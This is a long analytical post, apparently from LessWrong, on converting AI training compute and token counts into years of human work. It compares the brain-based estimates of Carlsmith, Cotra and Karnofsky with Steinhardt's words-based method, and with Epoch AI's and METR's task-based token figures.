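Commenters on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, disagree about this point. One suggests that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud could have up to 1.2 trillion active parameters, but guesses that 800 billion is more likely. Someone asks in reply why closed models should still have one active parameter in eight when Kimi K2 has about one in thirty. If a model with 10 trillion parameters were as sparse as Kimi K2, it would have only 330 billion active, a quarter of Nesov's figure. The companies have published nothing that settles the matter, so the ratio of 500 trillion is best treated as an example of the ratio a plausible model of this size would have.

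Nesov also expects training text to run short. He projects about 2 × 10^28 FLOP and 7.9 trillion active parameters for the largest models of 2028, which implies a token ratio of roughly 1,300 trillion. Compute would have grown 15-fold by then but the token ratio only 2.5-fold, compared with 3.9-fold under square-root growth. Developers can train on the same text several times, and each repetition counts towards D because it takes as much compute as the first pass. But Nesov assumes they would make up part of the shortage by using larger models, which lowers the ratio.

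### What counts as training?

All the token ratios so far use the final pre-training run, sometimes with a short additional stage. For example, GLM-5's 28.5 trillion tokens include 27 trillion tokens of general training text. Most of the rest were used to teach the model to handle longer contexts and perform multi-step tasks. Post-training then turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions, reasons and uses tools.

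Post-training can involve several models. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, all from the same pre-trained model, then used distillation to combine their abilities in a single model. The final model depends on the specialists' training, but its own token count does not include it. Distillation can also be part of pre-training. According to the comparison of 23 models, Google trained the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens with the help of a larger teacher model. The usual formula gives a token ratio of 24 trillion. If the teacher had three times as many parameters and processed all the same text, its forward passes would have used as much compute as training the smaller model did, and including them would double the ratio to 48 trillion.

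Nesov thinks that GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.1 were probably all built on the same pre-training run. If so, a forecaster can include the whole run when calculating each model's token ratio, but adding the three models' training compute to find OpenAI's total would count that run three times.

Experiments are probably the largest omission. Before a final run, developers train many smaller models to test methods and reduce the risk of failure. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate how much OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2024. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which put the research cost incurred in 2024 at $2 billion. It then combined training and research into $5 billion for research and development, because outsiders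 don't know how OpenAI separates the two.

To find out how much of this went to final runs, Epoch AI looked at models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive to train. At Epoch AI's estimate of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, its run would have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, with a middle value of about $400 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The middle of that range is less than a tenth of the compute for GPT-4.5, and most of the other models probably took even less.

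Together, the final runs probably accounted for about a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest presumably went to experiments, trial runs and models OpenAI had not released. The total is uncertain because it comes from documents shown to investors in September 2024 and includes a projection for the last quarter. But even the highest figure for GPT-4.5 is less than 25% of that total.

Whether to include the compute used for experiments depends on what is being estimated. Developers use experiments to discover how to build a model, so they matter when estimating the compute needed to reach a new level of ability. But the knowledge they produce also goes into later models, and a competitor who learns the method can skip many of the experiments.

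### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Reinforcement learning changes the calculation differently because it consists largely of generating text. The model writes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug in a program. Software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make the more successful ones more likely. The model writes its own training text, so D no longer describes how much compute went into training.

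Generating a token takes 2N FLOP, and training on it takes another 6N. If the developer trains on every attempt, each generated token therefore takes 8N FLOP instead of 6N and adds 4 tokens to the token ratio instead of 3. If the developer trains on only a fraction f of the generated text, each generated token takes (2 + 6f)N FLOP and adds 1 + 3f to the ratio, or 1.3 if nine tenths of the text is discarded. Scoring the attempts may add more compute, especially if another model does it or the task involves running a large program.

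Reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of chip time than of FLOP, because utilisation is lower when a model generates text. Suppose utilisation is 15 per cent for generation and 40 per cent for training. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP but almost half of the chip time. Chips can also stand idle while they wait for the longest attempts to finish. The GLM-5 team separated generation from training so that neither has to wait for the other. If half of a run was reinforcement learning, an outsider who estimates training compute from chips and time will overestimate it by assuming the utilisation of ordinary pre-training.

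Few outsiders know how much compute the leading companies use for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumed that for OpenAI's early reasoning models, from o1-preview to o3, it took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute used to train the underlying model. The share has since grown at some companies. When xAI introduced Grok 4, it presented the model's reinforcement learning as using about as much compute as its pre-training.

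Using synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, adds the compute needed to generate it. The token ratio would rise by only a third even if a developer generated all the training text with a model the same size as the one being trained. It would rise further if the generating model were larger or the developer discarded much of its output. Reusing the same text in several training runs would spread the compute used to generate it over more models.

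The next table shows the effect of adding each item to the pre-training of a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. The added amounts are assumptions, not estimates of DeepSeek's own compute use. They come from the examples above, except for the share of synthetic text, which is arbitrary.

| Compute included | Token ratio |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 99 trillion |
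| With a third of the text written by a model of the same size | 110 trillion |
| With reinforcement learning at 1 per cent of pre-training compute | 100 trillion |
| With reinforcement learning at 30 per cent | 129 trillion |
| With reinforcement learning equal to pre-training | 198 trillion |
| With experiments, if the final run is a tenth of the total | 990 trillion |

Training for longer on the same chips raises the token ratio but not the number of copies. If the pre-training lasts 90 days, the cluster could generate about 13 million tokens per second, enough for 255,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. Adding 90 days of reinforcement learning on the same chips, at the same utilisation, would double the training compute and therefore the token ratio, but the cluster could still run only 255,000 copies. Counting earlier experiments on these chips would also raise the ratio without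 adding copies. Experiments add copies only if they ran on other chips while these were in use, and only if the developer can also run the finished model on those other chips.

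## How is compute converted into years of human work?

To convert a training run into years of human work, a forecaster must assume how much compute equals a year of human thought. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky started from the computing power that might match a human brain and estimated about 300 million years of work from a single training run. A year later, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt started from the number of words a person thinks per minute and estimated 1.8 million years.

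Both totals are in calendar-years, meaning years of nonstop thinking at human speed. An employee's work-year is about 1,920 hours, so a calendar-year contains about 4.6 work-years.

### How much compute matches a brain?

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive.

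Carlsmith relied most on counting the signals between neurons. A neuron sends electrical pulses to other neurons through junctions called synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 2 pulses per second, for a total of 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 arrivals per second. He found estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, which allows one operation per arrival at the low end and about fifty at the high end.

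He gave less weight to estimates scaled up from the compute that artificial systems need to do part of the work of the retina and visual cortex. He also used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, since some kinds of computing require a minimum amount of energy under the laws of physics. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. A $10,000 AI chip of the time ran at about 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them would have reached 10^15, though a working system would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

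This is an estimate of what would be enough, and a more efficient design than the brain's might need far less. Carlsmith calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He also had little in neuroscience to check them against. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

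### From a brain to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020) forecast when AI would transform the economy. She used his estimate to work out how much compute it would take to run a transformative model and how much to train one. By "transformative" she meant, roughly, able to make the world economy grow ten times as fast.

Her central estimate for running the model is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the time the model takes to do as much as a person does in one second. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expected the AI designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain.

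For training, she multiplied the running cost by the amount of experience the model would need:

training compute = F × H × KP^α

Here F is the compute per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. KP^α is the number of training examples, which grows with model size at a rate she took from experiments. H, the effective horizon, is the subjective time needed to get enough feedback to tell whether one version of the model does better than another. Predicting the next word gives feedback at once, while learning to run a long research project might not give any for months. H was her largest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

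Dividing both sides by F leaves H × KP^α, the total length of the experience in training. So in this framework, the years of work that the training compute could buy afterwards are simply the years of experience that the model needed in order to learn. (The formula has no separate term for the backward pass, which matters little next to the other uncertainties.)

Cotra compared several ways to estimate the compute needed to train a model with 2020 methods. The last column below shows her median for each, divided by 10^16 FLOP/s.

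| Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Calendar-years |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10^28 | 32,000 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 32 million |
| The human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10 billion |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 95 billion |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 320 trillion |
| All of animal evolution | 10^41 | 320 quadrillion |

The lifetime estimate assumes that a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for a total of 10^24 FLOP. If a machine learned as efficiently as a person and ran as efficiently as a brain, the training overhang would be 32 years of thought by a single copy. Cotra thought this estimate was far too optimistic. GPT-3 had already been trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years. She multiplied the estimate by about a thousand. The median rose to 10^28 FLOP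 when she discounted amounts of compute so small that some company would already have succeeded with them.

In the brain-based conversion, a large overhang results mostly from slow learning. The more experience a model needs to reach human ability, the more human-equivalent work its developer's computers could do once it gets there.

Cotra put most weight on the three neural-network estimates, which differ by a factor of ten million. Karnofsky, who has written about her method at length, doesn't claim it is very precise either. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes, he accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard and defends the method as a way to set limits on a forecast.

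### Karnofsky's 300 million years

In a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level system takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the training compute could run one copy for about 300 million years or several hundred million copies for a year each.

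He notes that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. These comparisons understate how much work the copies could do because, unlike people, they would work around the clock. The total is about 1.4 billion work-years, more than a quarter of what 5 billion people of working age could do in a year.

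Both inputs are assumptions that Karnofsky chose to describe a world in which human-level AI arrives fairly soon, around 2036. His figure of 10^30 FLOP is about ten times what Cotra expected a developer to be able to afford by then, and falls at about the 30th percentile of her short-horizon estimate. It is also nearly 800 times the training compute that Vladimir Nesov estimates for the largest models of 2026.

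Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run a model, 10^14 FLOP/s, is more questionable. He describes it as about a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. That is right for her estimate of the brain, but her central estimate for a model is 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundred times his figure. Using her figure would reduce his 300 million years to 3 million.

A tenfold change in either input changes the answer tenfold:

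| Training compute | Run at 10^13 FLOP/s | Run at 10^14 FLOP/s | Run at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 FLOP | 320 million years | 32 million | 3.2 million |
| 10^30 FLOP | 3.2 billion | 320 million | 32 million |
| 10^31 FLOP | 32 billion | 3.2 billion | 320 million |

The range Carlsmith found plausible for the brain extends further, to 10^17 FLOP/s, at which 10^30 FLOP would equal only 320,000 years of human work. Even if the training compute were known exactly, this range would leave the result uncertain by a factor of ten thousand.

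The table changes one input while holding the other fixed. This is the right way to test Karnofsky's calculation, but in real models the two inputs change together. A compute-optimal model that takes ten times the compute to run takes a hundred times the compute to train, so the years of work would also rise tenfold. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions would have given a larger total than his. With running compute of 10^16 FLOP/s, that is true for her medium and long horizons, but her short horizon gives 32 million years, a tenth of his figure.

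### Counting words instead

Steinhardt's method uses the speed of human thought, so it needs no estimate of the brain's compute. He took that speed to be 380 words a minute, which is about 500 tokens a minute at four tokens to every three words. A calendar year of thought is then about 263 million tokens, and dividing a token ratio by this number gives years.

He tried it first on GPT-3, whose token ratio of about 900 billion comes to 3,400 years of thought. This is close to Cotra's estimate that a person would need 3,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. The two figures are close because the token ratio is three times the number of tokens in the training text, and the thinking speed Steinhardt used is nearly three times the reading speed Cotra used. As a rough rule, then, the compute used to train a model could generate about as many years of human thought as the number of years a person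 would need to read its training text.

Steinhardt then projected the figure to a hypothetical large model of 2030. Besiroglu and colleagues had extrapolated past trends to a training run of 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP in that year, and the forecast on Metaculus was 2.3 × 10^27 for the start of 2031. Steinhardt chose 10^28, which is close to their geometric mean and about 33,000 times GPT-3's training compute. Under compute-optimal training, the token ratio grows with the square root of training compute, so it would rise about 180-fold, which gives 620,000 years. But GPT-3 was about four times too large for its compute budget, and correcting for this raises the total to 2.5 million years.

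Finally he adjusted for the supply of text. If high-quality writing ran out and nothing could replace it, the overhang would grow only 8-fold instead of 180-fold. If developers had models write new training text and threw most of it away, training would take more compute per useful token and the growth might reach 300-fold. Steinhardt guessed 100-fold. His published total is 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million that he widened by judgement. (His steps as printed give about 1.4 million at this point, but the gap is tiny compared with the range.)

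The formula for compute-optimal training gives nearly the same answer more directly. A run of 10^28 FLOP has a token ratio of about 550 trillion, which at 263 million tokens a year is 2.1 million calendar-years. Steinhardt's 2.5 million is higher because he rounded the correction for GPT-3's size up to 4, when it is closer to 3.4 if training is optimal at 20 tokens per parameter. His final estimate of 1.8 million is lower because he expected a shortage of text.

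The same division works for models that already exist:

| Model | Token ratio | Calendar-years | Work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.9 trillion | 3,400 | 16,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99 trillion | 380,000 | 1.7 million |
| Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026 | 500 trillion | 1.9 million | 8.7 million |
| Compute-optimal model, 10^28 FLOP | 550 trillion | 2.1 million | 9.5 million |

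If Nesov's uncertain estimate is right, the largest models reached Steinhardt's total for 2030 about four years early and with about an eighth of the training compute he expected, because they are sparse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose figures are public, comes close to the bottom of Steinhardt's range with a thousandth of the compute.

### Where the 2.4 months come from

Steinhardt also forecast that the 2030 model would produce words about five times as fast as a person thinks, with a range from half to 20 times human speed. He started from timings from April 2023, in which Lev McKinney had models count up from 1. GPT-4 wrote about 370 words a minute, almost exactly the speed Steinhardt assumed for human thought, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about 1,200.

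At five times human speed, a copy does a year of human thinking in 2.4 months, so 1.8 million copies could do 1.8 million years of work in that time. This is the version of the forecast that people tend to repeat.

Running copies faster doesn't raise a cluster's total output, so the training cluster would need as long to do 1.8 million years of work as it took to train the model. If training lasted 1.2 years, which Steinhardt uses elsewhere as an upper limit, the cluster could run 1.5 million copies at human speed and finish the work in 1.2 years. Finishing in 2.4 months would take six times as many chips. Steinhardt thinks a developer might find up to ten times the compute by using other machines, so this is possible.

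A developer could also make each copy run faster by accepting less total output. Steinhardt describes a way of dividing each matrix multiplication among many more chips, so that each chip finishes its part sooner. He estimates that a developer could trade k^3 ordinary copies for one copy that runs k^2 times as fast, which lowers total output by a factor of k. With k equal to 5, a model already running at 5 times human speed would run at 125 times. A year of thought would then take about three days, and the compute would be enough for 360,000 such years instead of 1.8 million. For GPT-3, he calculated that the method could use 576 chips and guessed that the real gain in speed would be about 30-fold after overheads. The extra speed could be worth the lost output for work in which each step depends on the one before.

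### Years of thinking and years of employment

To make such large numbers easier to picture, Rose Hadshar estimated how many people it would take to match Steinhardt's forecast of 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. Assuming that people work 8 hours a day, 5 days a week and 50 weeks a year, she concluded that it would take about 40 million of them. For comparison, there are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and Germany's labour force is about 44 million.

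Her answer depends on the difference between calendar-years and work-years. Doing 1.8 million years of work in a fifth of a year takes 9 million people if they never stop working. People who work 2,000 hours a year work less than a quarter of the time, so the same work takes 4.4 times as many people.

A calendar-year has 8,766 hours and a work-year of 240 eight-hour days has 1,920, so one calendar-year equals about 4.6 work-years. Steinhardt's 1.8 million calendar-years become 8.2 million work-years, and his range becomes 1.8 to 46 million. Only the unit has changed, so reading "1.8 million years of work" as what 1.8 million employees do in a year understates his estimate by a factor of about 4.6.

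To give a sense of scale for smaller totals, Hadshar also calculated how much time different groups put in each day. The world's PhD students together study for a little over 8,000 years a day. AI researchers work nearly 200 years a day, and OpenAI's staff, at its size then, about 10 months. Steinhardt's forecast of about 25,000 years a day is three times the PhD students' total and more than a hundred times the AI researchers'.

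Work-years are the right unit for comparisons with a workforce, but they assume that an hour at work is an hour of thought. A reader of Hadshar's post pointed out that people aren't productive for all of their working hours and suggested counting only about three quarters of them, which would raise the machines' total in work-years further. One could also argue for the opposite adjustment, since researchers may have good ideas outside working hours. The same reader calculated that 9 billion people working 8 hours would together do about 8.2 million years of work in a day. At that rate, the whole of humanity would do Steinhardt's 1.8 million years of work in less than two hours.

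### Why the two totals are so far apart

Karnofsky's total is about 170 times Steinhardt's, mostly because Karnofsky assumed 10^30 FLOP of training compute and Steinhardt 10^28, which accounts for a factor of 100. Very little of the difference comes from the choice of yardstick, which was the brain for Karnofsky and words for Steinhardt.

The rest is the compute needed to run the model. Spreading 10^28 FLOP over 1.8 million years implies that one copy at human speed uses about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Karnofsky assumed 10^14 FLOP/s. The two figures are within a factor of two of each other, although one started from synapses and the other from inner speech.

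The agreement is partly luck. Karnofsky based his estimate of the compute needed to run the model on the brain, so it would stay the same whatever the size of the training run. Steinhardt's estimate depends on the size of the model, and a compute-optimal model trained with 10^30 FLOP would have ten times as many parameters as one trained with 10^28 FLOP. Steinhardt said he would expect about 18 million years at 10^30 FLOP, so for the same training run, Karnofsky's total would be about 17 times as large. For a training run of 10^28 FLOP, Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run the model gives 3.2 million years, which is well within Steinhardt's range.

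### Is inner speech a fair measure of thought?

The figure of 380 words a minute comes from Korba's research on inner speech, the words people hear in their heads as they think. Steinhardt preferred it partly because it was close to the rates at which people read (about 300 words a minute) and can follow speech (about 400), although they speak at only about 160. Korba also reported that people tend to think in flashes of a few words, and that the rate of thought is about 4,200 words a minute when those flashes are written out as full sentences.

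The result depends heavily on the choice of rate. The table applies each rate to Steinhardt's forecast. The typing speed comes from Cotra, who put good typing at slightly over one word a second.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Calendar-years |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | about 60 | 11 million |
| Speaking | 160 | 4.3 million |
| Reading | 300 | 2.3 million |
| Inner speech as people experience it | 380 | 1.8 million |
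| Inner speech in full sentences | 4,200 | 160,000 |

For a model that reasons in writing, the last row is arguably the fair comparison. Language models mostly write full sentences, so they use ten or more words for a thought that a person has instantly. Steinhardt acknowledges that models are wordy and thinks training could make them more concise, but he isn't sure they could become as concise as human thought. If they can't, his figure of 1.8 million years should be closer to 160,000.

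The top of the table fits better when the model's words are the finished product. Nobody writes working code or a well-sourced argument at 380 words a minute, and a model that does so gets more done than a person thinking at that speed. Even typing speed overstates how fast people produce finished work, since people who write for a living spend much of the day not typing. Which row applies therefore depends on how much of a model's output is reasoning and how much is usable work, which varies by task.

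The number of tokens per word is also uncertain. Steinhardt suspected that the usual ratio of four tokens to three words was too low and that two tokens per word might be more realistic, which would reduce the estimate from 1.8 million years to 1.2 million.

Words are a poor unit for measuring thought that doesn't take place in words, such as recognising a face or steering a car. Cotra considered such tasks when she estimated how often a model would have to run to keep up with a person. An ordinary reaction takes about a quarter of a second and a fighter pilot's about a tenth, so a model that acts once per forward pass would need 4 to 10 passes a second. Steinhardt's 500 tokens a minute is about 8 a second, which is within that range, so his rate is reasonable for these tasks, although the reason is reaction time rather than inner speech.

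The two methods' agreement on the 2030 forecast proves little, because they give very different results for a real model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Measured in words, that is 380,000 years of thought. At 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain, it is about 310 years. The results differ because the model needs only 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s to write 500 tokens a minute, less than a tenth of the lowest brain estimate in Carlsmith's range. Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026 gives about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, just above that lowest estimate.

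Karnofsky's conversion is meant for a model that can do whatever a person can, so it doesn't strictly apply to DeepSeek's. But a gap of more than a thousandfold needs explaining. A minute of a model's text may contain much less thought than a minute of a person's, or useful thinking may take far less compute than the brain comparison suggests. The abilities of current models make the second explanation hard to dismiss, but counting synapses or words can't show how much of the gap it explains. Finding out requires giving models and people the same tasks and counting the tokens the models use.

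## How many tokens does a day of real work take?

In late 2025, an AI model working on software tasks used roughly 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do what a person does in an eight-hour day. The estimate comes from giving a model a task that takes a person a known number of hours, counting the tokens the model uses to finish it, dividing by those hours, and multiplying by eight. With this estimate, a forecaster can convert a token ratio into work-years without guessing how fast people think or how much compute a brain uses.

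### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an article for Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) asked how many people's work OpenAI's chips could do on the tasks that GPT-5, the company's main model at the time, could already handle. They first estimated, in two ways, how many tokens OpenAI could generate in a day.

The first estimate starts from hardware. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that about 44 per cent, or 480,000, were running finished models. Dividing those 480,000 chips' roughly 10^25 FLOP a day by GPT-5's estimated compute per token gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which the article rounds to 10 to 100 trillion.

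The second estimate starts from the number of messages. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, so it was probably handling about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for customers who use GPT-5 through their own software gives 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

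As a check, it compared this with the 35 trillion tokens a day that Google's models processed. The check is weaker than it looks because that total may include the tokens that models read as well as the ones they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) says that a more recent total from Google "very likely" includes both.

A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens a day would equal 80 million workers. This assumes that a token of GPT-5's output is worth as much as a token of human thought.

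The alternative uses tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, without a person directing each step. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success changes with that time. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people.

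Epoch AI combined the two conversions because the value of a token varies by task. For example, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest, so METR's software tasks may understate what it can do on other tasks. The combined median is 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the task-based range on a logarithmic scale.

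*Compute as People*, a post by the blogger caseymilkweed, uses prices to reach a similar result. At the prices developers charge for their models, agents could do about 13 hours of expert work for $80, or roughly $6 an hour. The post equates $6 with half an hour on an H100, so one chip-hour would do two hours of human work. Epoch AI's median implies about five, since 7 million people working eight hours do 56 million hours of work and 480,000 chips running all day supply 11.5 million chip-hours. Both calculations rely on METR's research, so they could share an error in how it matches agents with people.

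### The comparison with a brain

Epoch AI also tries the brain-based method in the same article. Dividing 10^25 FLOP a day by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain gives about 116,000 workers, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000 and describes as "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate of 7 million. The factor of 500 is a mistake, because 7 million is only 70 times 100,000, or 60 times the unrounded figure. It would fit an estimate of around 50 million workers. The article's subtitle mentions "tens of millions of digital workers", so the factor may be left over from an earlier draft.

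Even a factor of 60 is too high, because the 7 million workers each work eight hours a day, while the 116,000 brains run for 24. Those brains would do the work of about 350,000 people on eight-hour shifts, a twentieth of Epoch AI's median. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, would put the number of workers anywhere from 3,500 to 35 million. That range includes Epoch AI's median, so the two methods don't clearly disagree.

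As found earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute came to about 1,200 times as many years of thought when measured in words as when measured in brains. Part of that gap came from treating a model's tokens as equal to human thoughts. If the model needed as many tokens per task as GPT-5, the gap would shrink to between 36 and 360 times. The remaining gap suggests that, on work models can already do, they need much less compute than a brain-based estimate implies.

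### From a company to a training run

The same method works for a training run, with the token ratio in place of OpenAI's daily output. A work-year of 240 days takes between 190 million and 1.9 billion tokens. Dividing DeepSeek-V3's token ratio of 44 trillion by these figures gives 23,000 to 230,000 work-years, compared with about 760,000 in the estimate based on thinking speed.

| Model | Token ratio | Work-years by tasks | Work-years by thinking speed |
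|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44 trillion | 23,000 to 230,000 | 760,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99 trillion | 52,000 to 520,000 | 1.7 million |
| Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026 | 500 trillion | 260,000 to 2.6 million | 8.7 million |
| Compute-optimal model, 10^28 FLOP | 550 trillion | 290,000 to 2.9 million | 9.5 million |

The task-based totals are 3 to 33 times lower in every row, because a workday takes that many times more tokens than a day of human thinking. All of them are based on GPT-5's token use. DeepSeek-V3, an older and weaker model, might need more tokens for the same tasks or fail at them.

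The totals also don't account for chips being used less fully in inference than in training. DeepSeek-V3's 54 days on 2,048 chips amount to about 400 million tokens per chip per day, while OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day on 480,000 chips amount to about 40 million. GPT-5 is probably larger than DeepSeek-V3, which would explain part of the tenfold difference.

### Tokens written and tokens read

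An agent reads far more than it writes, so the number of tokens in a workday depends on which ones a forecaster counts. The agents in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in an eight-hour run, according to figures that caseymilkweed quotes. Using only the output tokens, DeepSeek-V3's training compute would equal about 370,000 work-years. Using every token, it would equal about 6,200. (The eight hours here are the length of the run, so the comparison also assumes that an agent gets as much done in that time as a person.)

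Input grows so large because the agent's software usually resends the whole history of the task to the model at each step. Suppose a task begins with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each of 50 steps adds 2,000 more. The distinct text comes to about 110,000 tokens, but the recorded input is nearly 3 million. Doubling the number of steps would almost quadruple the recorded input.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured agents' token use on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. They ran eight models four times on each problem. An agent used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single coding question, and about 1,200 times as many as a model having a conversation about code. Most of the agents' tokens were input tokens.

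Providers can keep the KV cache from one step to the next, so the model processes only the new text and reuses its earlier work on the rest. They charge much less for each cached token. But in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that Bai and colleagues examined in detail, there were so many cached tokens that they were still the largest part of the bill at every stage of the work.

For a calculation based on training compute, the best count is the output tokens plus the input tokens that the model reads for the first time. Each of these takes about 2N FLOP, as the token ratio assumes. A cached token takes no new forward pass, but every new token still has to attend to it, and the chips have to fetch it from memory. This extra work matters with long contexts. Epoch AI estimates that the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had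 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million a second with 128,000 tokens of input.

The distinction also makes the estimate of 7 million digital workers less certain. The hardware estimate counts all the tokens that OpenAI's chips could process, whether the model reads or writes them. Epoch AI prices GPT-5's tokens on METR's tasks as output, at $10 per million, and calculates that GPT-5 does an hour of human work for $1 to $10. If those tasks also required a lot of reading that the token count leaves out, OpenAI's chips could support fewer digital workers than estimated.

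### Has the amount gone up?

Newer models need fewer tokens for a task of fixed difficulty. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27 per cent of the same university-level mathematics problems. o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2, set to reason less, used 5 million in December.

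The evidence for work on a computer is similar but weaker. In simulations reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored lower. The figures are OpenAI's own, and a model can save time by generating tokens faster as well as by generating fewer.

Work is much more expensive at the limit of what a model can do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord read the cost of agents from a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, and divided the cost of a task by the hours a human engineer would need for it. At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for the engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of about 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on tasks of two hours. OpenAI's o3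 reached $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could do, and it still failed half the time.

At $10 per million output tokens, $120 would buy 12 million tokens. An eight-hour workday at 12 million tokens an hour would take 96 million, twelve times the top of Epoch AI's range, and the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 could run it for fewer than 2,000 work-years. Ord suspects the chart overstates the prices of OpenAI's models, perhaps by several times. But a wrong price would change both of GPT-5's figures by the same factor, so the ninefold increase between 45-minute and two-hour tasks would remain.

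This is a problem for Epoch AI's estimate, which multiplies an hour's tokens by eight. That works if the day consists of eight separate one-hour tasks. But for a single task that takes a person all day, an agent may need far more than eight times the tokens, or be unable to finish.

Ord found that models that can do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, even at their cheapest. He had only a few models to compare and calls the evidence moderate. METR also lets agents keep working until their results stop improving, so its total spending on a model is a poor measure of how much the model needed.

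Epoch AI acknowledges in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that tasks models have only just become able to do often need more steps, and so more tokens, but adds that the cost of any given ability then falls quickly. In research quoted by METR (2026), Jessica McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by handling more tasks with greater reliability, and less by using fewer tokens.

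Companies' records show heavier use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Assuming 25 input tokens for each output token, Epoch AI calculates that each employee averaged about 1 million output tokens a day. Some engineers at Apple can reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. Both amounts are within the range Epoch AI had earlier treated as a full day's work by one digital worker. But these people were using the models to help with their own jobs, and token counts don't measure how much extra work got done. The total number of tokens that models process has been growing about tenfold a year, mostly because people are using AI more.

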